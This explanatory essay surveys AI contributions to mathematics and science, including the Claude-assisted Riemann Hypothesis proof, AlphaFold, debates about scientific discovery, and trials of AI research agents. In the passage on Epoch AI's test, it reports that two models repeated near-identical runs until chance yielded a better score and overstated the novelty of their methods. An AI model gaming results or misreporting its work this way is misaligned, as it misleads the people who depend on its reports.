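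On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude. Aaronson (2026) chose the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* to mock a 2021 phrase for language models, but many readers missed the irony.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. The proof derives from Stepanov's argument for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. It uses multiplicity, the number of times an expression vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge combined two ideas in a simplified setting and worked out where to carry them over. This led the pair to chains of theta lifts, a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function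 into another, with each lift imitating multiplicity. Claude suggested the length of the chain, about √*X* for a sum over numbers up to *X*, or a thousand lifts for a sum up to a million. Alpöge describes this as one of tens of such contributions and says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He is an Anthropic employee describing his own work, and outsiders would need the full exchange to divide the credit more precisely.

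The Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is correct. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled every file, confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran a second, independently written checker, which found no errors. Laboratory science has no check as quick or as conclusive. Rubinstein also confirmed a 76,000-line version from 25 November, which is less than half a per cent of the original length.

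Number theorists have not yet settled whether the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains new ideas. The atlas *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) places the difficulty in a single estimate about primes and describes the steps from that estimate to the hypothesis as well understood. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, a 265-page draft dated 22 November, reduces its version of the estimate to thirteen further statements and proves none of them outright. The guide therefore does not explain the part of the proof most likely to contain a new idea.

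Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics "as far as mathematicians can yet tell". He is not a mathematician, but he classified the proof's steps using a list of 35 fields of mathematics. The steps fall in 12 of these fields, and 29% of the links between steps join different fields. Both figures are the highest among the five proofs he compared. They suggest that the proof is unusually broad, but they can't rule out a new theory, because his method assigns every file to an existing field.

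Zador also compares Claude's approach to the search by which the computer Deep Blue won at chess, since every theorem already follows from the axioms and a proof is a path to it. But Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is also such a path, so the comparison does not distinguish machines from people. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' move 37 moment. Later Go programs made move 37 look less exceptional, and first impressions of this proof may also need revising, in either direction. If the proof rests on a new connection between old areas, it would satisfy Tao's second condition without refuting Schneier and Rafi's claim.

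Credit is more contentious for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI announced in September that its AI had shown they can break down when an outside force pushes the fluid. As Live Science reported that month, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result on the same day as the Riemann proof (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's proof is still valid but is weaker evidence that a machine originated the approach.

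### Whether a proof must give people understanding

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede reject the claim that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They distinguish a logical proof, which is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, share and use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a very long logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. AI can now produce a logical proof that is not intelligible, and De Toffoli and Duede call the result an answer rather than a solution. They add that mathematicians also create concepts, ask questions and train one another, so even an intelligible AI proof would not mean that AI had "solved" mathematics.

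De Toffoli and Duede hold people to the same standard, under which an inspiring argument with gaps also fails. They cite the complaint that one of William Thurston's great theorems became a "roadblock" because its proofs were incomplete. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they extend the argument to November's result, which Alpöge released without a paper to explain it.

Tao had answered part of this in the March interview with Patel, saying that anyone can take a Lean proof apart, study each lemma separately, remove what is unnecessary and ask other AI systems to summarise it. He accepted that some theorems may never have an enlightening proof. The proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, still depends on a computer checking a huge number of cases. But people have already made some AI proofs intelligible. Alon and colleagues reduced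 the unit distance argument to a few pages, and number theorists were explaining the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks. The Lean file for the Riemann proof shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days, though shortening the file does not by itself explain the proof.

A theorem can also be useful before anyone understands its proof. Mathematicians have derived many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those results now hold without that assumption. De Toffoli and Duede can reply that the techniques in a good proof are often worth more than the theorem. That is a reasonable view of what mathematicians want, but it does not show that the machine's proof contains no new idea, since an unreadable proof may contain one that nobody has recognised. If intelligibility is part of solving a problem, whether Claude and Alpöge solved this one in November depends on how well other people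 come to understand the proof in later years.

### Whether critics moved the goalposts

The dates give limited support to the charge, often made by defenders of AI, that critics invent a harder test whenever a machine passes the old one. Wolf wrote in March 2025 that an elegant AI proof would not amount to a paradigm shift. Schneier and Rafi asked for a new conceptual framework three months before the Riemann proof, so they would be applying the same test if they now judged that the proof lacked one. De Toffoli and Duede published their argument only after the Navier–Stokes announcement, but they draw on a 1994 essay by Thurston and on the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million each for the Navier–Stokes and Riemann problems. The institute says proof matters because it "gives not only certitude, but also understanding". Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann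 hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the institute has not decided whether to pay for the Riemann proof, and that its president says the rules date from before AI.

The charge is fairer against people who treated the Riemann hypothesis as the test. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that people had named it in advance more often than any other problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the solution arrived, forecasters were still predicting one around 2035. Many people also believed that a proof would require a deep new insight. They may have been wrong, or the proof may contain that insight, and only studying the proof can show which. Concluding that the problem needed no insight because an AI solved it makes the objection impossible to refute.

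One safeguard is to judge human proofs by the same standard. Daniel Litt, another of the nine commentators on the unit distance proof, points to well-known problems that people solved with short, clever arguments, such as Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture. Few mathematicians would call Dvir's proof unoriginal just because it looks simple afterwards.

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) defends moving the goalposts as part of a mathematician's job. He argues that the importance of a theorem is a human judgement, and that nobody would blame appraisers for quickly marking down gold if somebody invented alchemy. He is right that mathematicians may value proofs less once machines can produce them easily. But a critic who said that machines could never prove such theorems made a factual claim, and a later change in what mathematicians value does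 not make it true.

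## Whether AI can do empirical science

A computer can check a proof, but testing whether an idea about proteins or planets is true requires measurement. The most frequently cited AI success in empirical science is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

### AlphaFold and what counts as a discovery

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold takes the order of the amino acids and compares it with related proteins from other species, because two places in the chain that tend to mutate together are often touching in the folded protein. It then predicts the atoms' positions and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

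In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published, so it could not have copied the answers. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and a score of about 90 is comparable with a laboratory result. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, and David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

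The philosopher Alessandra Buccella, in Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, denies that AlphaFold provides new knowledge about proteins on its own. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that people had solved, and she thinks it only makes analyzing existing information more efficient. But a chemist who solves a structure in the laboratory also depends on other people's methods and data, and still learns something nobody knew before. Many of AlphaFold's predictions are for proteins whose shapes nobody had worked out, so a correct one is new knowledge in the same sense.

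Another complaint is that AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without explaining how the chain folds or which forces drive it. Explaining folding is a separate problem that AlphaFold has not solved. But Kepler's laws described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them, and people still call them discoveries. Dividing the credit between people and program is harder. The Nobel committee credited the people, and people did choose the problem, collect the data over half a century and design the network, but the program produced structures that its designers could not have predicted themselves.

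### Arguments that science needs more than prediction

AlphaFold had a clear question and plenty of solved examples. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that some of the greatest discoveries had neither. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds. Deduction works out what follows from a rule, induction infers a rule from many examples, and abduction proposes a new hypothesis to explain something surprising. For example, when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers suggested that an unseen planet, later named Neptune, was pulling on it. Zahavy thinks LLMs have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump.

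His example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began, Newton's theory fitted almost every observation. The one known exception was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet, Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein was bothered instead by a clash between theories, because Newton's gravity acted at a distance while electromagnetism worked through fields. He then imagined a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and concluded that a person cannot feel the difference between gravity and acceleration, which is now called the equivalence principle.

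Zahavy accepts that a modern LLM might notice the clash and could plausibly derive the theory given Einstein's assumptions. He denies that it could come up with the equivalence principle, because Einstein got there by imagining a bodily sensation and an LLM has only text. To address this, he suggests simulated worlds in which a model can act and see what happens.

Zahavy's history shows that fitting the data was not enough, but it does not show that a discoverer needs a body. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point to Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed units. He reached this idea through mathematics, without having to imagine any sensation. They also cite a reply to Zahavy noting that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations from quantum field theory. That example is weaker, since Feynman already knew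 the equations he was trying to reach.

Balani and Panda still doubt that LLMs can make the jump. They think a system abandons a rule only when keeping it has bad physical consequences, and that a model with fixed weights suffers none when it is wrong. In their account, classical physics predicted infinite energy and Planck could not accept this. In fact, new measurements in the autumn of 1900 contradicted the formula Planck had been defending, so he found one that fitted and then introduced units of energy to derive it. Physicists made the infinity a central problem only later. Planck was responding to a prediction error, and training already penalises models for such errors.

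*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) directly tests a much smaller jump than Einstein's. The researchers gave 14 models 259 abstract problems in which the stated constraints ruled out the obvious answer and allowed only one other. Several models found the correct answer. But the constraints showed that something had to change, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself which assumption to give up.

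Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, argues in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that whether AI can do empirical science depends on whether scientists already agree about what counts as data. He says that the program BACON found Kepler's laws in figures that already fitted them, while Kepler had to separate the data from the noise. Collins accepts that machines can make discoveries in closed domains, such as protein folding, where the data are clean or the rules are fixed. At the frontier, he argues, researchers have to decide what to look for and invent new language for problems nobody foresaw. He believes they do this as members of a community, and that a machine outside that community cannot take part.

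Collins sets consciousness aside and asks only whether a machine can mimic a member of the group well enough, so people can test his claim against what machines produce. The claim also rules out less of what forecasters predict than his title suggests, because he classes molecular biology as "hypernormal" science, which explores a domain whose basic entities nobody disputes any longer, and Amodei's compressed century is mainly about biology and medicine.

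Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who study management, argue in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that people can hold theories that defy the available data. An LLM reflects what most of its texts support, so one trained on everything written by 1633 would have rejected Galileo's claim that the Earth moves around the sun. Their main example is powered flight, which many experts around 1900 thought impossible or far off. The Wright brothers disagreed, and they used their theory of the problem to choose which experiments to run on lift, propulsion and steering.

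*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) provides some evidence of the difference Felin and Holweg describe. In its study of theories about race and gender inequality, LLMs were more likely than human scientists to revise their theories to fit new evidence, while the scientists updated selectively. Whether selective updating is a strength depends on whether the scientist's theory turns out to be right. The Wrights persisted and succeeded, but some astronomers also persisted in looking for Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. The Wrights also took data seriously. When published figures for lift proved unreliable, they built a wind tunnel and measured it themselves.

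A model can also pursue an idea that most of the texts it was trained on don't support. The OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture spent most of its written reasoning on a counterexample that few experts thought existed.

### Testing models on discoveries they have not seen

One way to test these arguments is to train a model only on texts from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. Hassabis's Einstein test is a version of this. Far less text survives from before 1915 than developers use to train a modern LLM, so a failure might only mean that the model had too little training data. A success would be doubtful if the training data included any later text or if the question gave a hint. Researchers can avoid the shortage of old text by testing current models on discoveries made after their training data ended.

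*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measured how much help a model needs to reach the main ideas of 87 popular deep-learning papers from May to September 2026. One model generates multiple-choice questions about the unknown idea and assigns a probability to each answer. A second model, given a summary of the paper, picks the answer that leads towards the idea. If the first model gave that answer a probability of *p*, the hint counts as −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so an answer with a probability of one in eight counts as three bits. The researchers prove that if the hints total *K* bits on average, the first model would reach the idea without help with a probability of at least 2<sup>−*K*</sup>. This resembles Gowers's proposal to measure a proof by the length of the hint an expert would need.

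The best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits. A mixture of three models needed 55.8 bits, which guarantees a chance of at least about one in 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> of reaching the idea unaided. That minimum is far too small for repeated guessing to work, but the true chance could be much higher. It is also the chance of reaching one particular idea, whereas a researcher needs only some good idea. The result counts against the claim that a model could never write down a new research idea, because the chance was above zero for most of these papers. However, an LLM judged whether the ideas matched, and the papers were probably not paradigm shifts.

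*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task that the research group Epoch AI set in October 2026. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better way to train LLMs. It compared their results with those of a recent human method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about that method. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and overstated how new their methods were.

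This test covered one discovery, and it measured more than originality. Owen and Bye report that newer models still failed to match the paper's result, even though their training data probably included the paper. Carrying out the idea was therefore difficult even for a model that did not have to generate it.

### Why experiments are harder to search than proofs

Machine learning is a convenient science in which to test AI because an experiment is a program that a computer can run. *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* (Neuroskeptic, 2026), a blog post by a pseudonymous neuroscientist, explains why success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields. Claude must have tried a vast number of strategies on the way to the Riemann proof, and Lean made the failures easy to reject and each smaller result safe to build on. Biologists can never be perfectly confident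 in their data, so they may build on a result that is wrong.

Even with good experiments, most positive results will be false if very few of the hypotheses tested are true. Suppose that five of 50,000 hypotheses are true, and that researchers test each one with an experiment that detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. They would get positive results for about four true hypotheses and about 2,500 false ones, so only about one positive result in 600 would be correct. Repeating the positive experiments would rule out many of the false hypotheses, but each round takes more time, animals or patients. An empirical scientist therefore has to pick good hypotheses before testing them, and can't make up for bad ones by testing more, as a mathematician using the proof checker Lean sometimes can.

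Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders. In October, OpenAI, with PerturbAI and Scripps Research, used thousands of agents to search data from millions of brain cells. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* calls the results "promising research leads", and they still need to be tested in experiments.

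### What scientists think of AI hypotheses

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked working scientists to judge hypotheses proposed by LLMs. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. From each paper they extracted the puzzle and its background, removed anything that gave away the authors' own hypotheses, and had 26 LLMs propose new ones. Each author who took part was asked to rate five of the proposals for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to adopt them. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

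The models that did not reason before answering produced similar ideas, while the reasoning models produced a wider range. Every model was less likely than the human authors to propose a null hypothesis, which is a claim that an effect or relationship does not exist. Bao and colleagues suggest this is because journals rarely publish such findings, so they rarely appear in the models' training data. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own. When deciding what to adopt, they gave an idea's probability of being true more than twice the weight of its novelty.

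The scientists did not rate rival human ideas in the same way, so the ratings cannot show that the AI ideas were worse than human ones. Nineteen of the 26 models were non-reasoning models, unlike most leading models now. Because every puzzle came from a human paper, the study provides little evidence about whether AI can ask good questions.

AI can evidently learn from examples some of the scientific taste needed to tell a fruitful idea from a useless one. Existing AI judges did little better than chance at predicting which of two hypotheses a scientist would find more novel. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the scientists' ratings, and it predicted biologists' choices correctly 69% of the time. Conference reviewers agreed about which of two papers was better 61% of the time, though the tasks differ, so this is only a rough benchmark. Bao and colleagues think it will be harder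 for a model to learn how scientific taste changes as a field develops.

Opinions of an untested idea can also mislead. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes earlier work in which people judged an LLM's research ideas more novel but less feasible than researchers' ideas. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, the LLM's advantage in novelty disappeared, and reviewers preferred the finished projects based on the researchers' ideas.

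### Trials of whole research projects

Agents that carry out their own ideas have done poorly too. *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch* (Ding and Li, 2025) found that AI made only incremental discoveries in a computer-supported genetics laboratory. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave newer agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). The agents did all the engineering without help, but they misjudged what was worth publishing, were bad at abandoning a failing approach, and responded uncreatively to flaws in the research design.

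In November, Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues published *A Society of AI Scientists*, which reported a much larger trial. Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed one another's work. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents talked in 229 chat rooms they had set up themselves, so the trial is also a rough test of Collins's view that new concepts come from communities.

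Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human preprints without being shown who wrote them. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored about two points higher for rigour and for matching claims to evidence, and 0.39 points lower for novelty. The novelty gap is too small to mean much, especially since Bao and colleagues found that AI judges agree only weakly with experts.

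The gap was wider in a comparison of 125 agent studies with 166 human papers on continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Among the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem, and 76% included a fix that beat the strongest existing method. The figures for the agents' studies were 20% and 11%. The comparison favours people, because leading conferences had accepted all the human papers, while the agents' studies had no such filter. But that selection may not explain a gap this wide. Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves. These results fit Collins's view so far, although they cover one community over twelve weeks.

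The agents were more willing than Bao's models to work with negative findings. Once these earned as much credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often, and only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Reporting a null result differs from proposing one, but the contrast suggests that some of the reluctance Bao and colleagues found depends on incentives. However, in 68% of 552 abstracts with null results, the agents mistook the lack of a significant effect for proof that there was no effect.

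### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had discovered an enzyme system resembling CRISPR after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that some people object to the idea of AI as a discoverer. They hold that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing collection of tools.

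CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times in September that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

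If the agents found the system independently, the Copenhagen work makes their result more credible, even though they were not the first to find it. If people steered them towards it, the result is weaker evidence that AI can choose where to look. The agents' complete logs, of the kind Mossel wants, would help settle this, but they would not show what the enzymes do. Nobody knew that as of early October, and biologists will have to find out in the laboratory.
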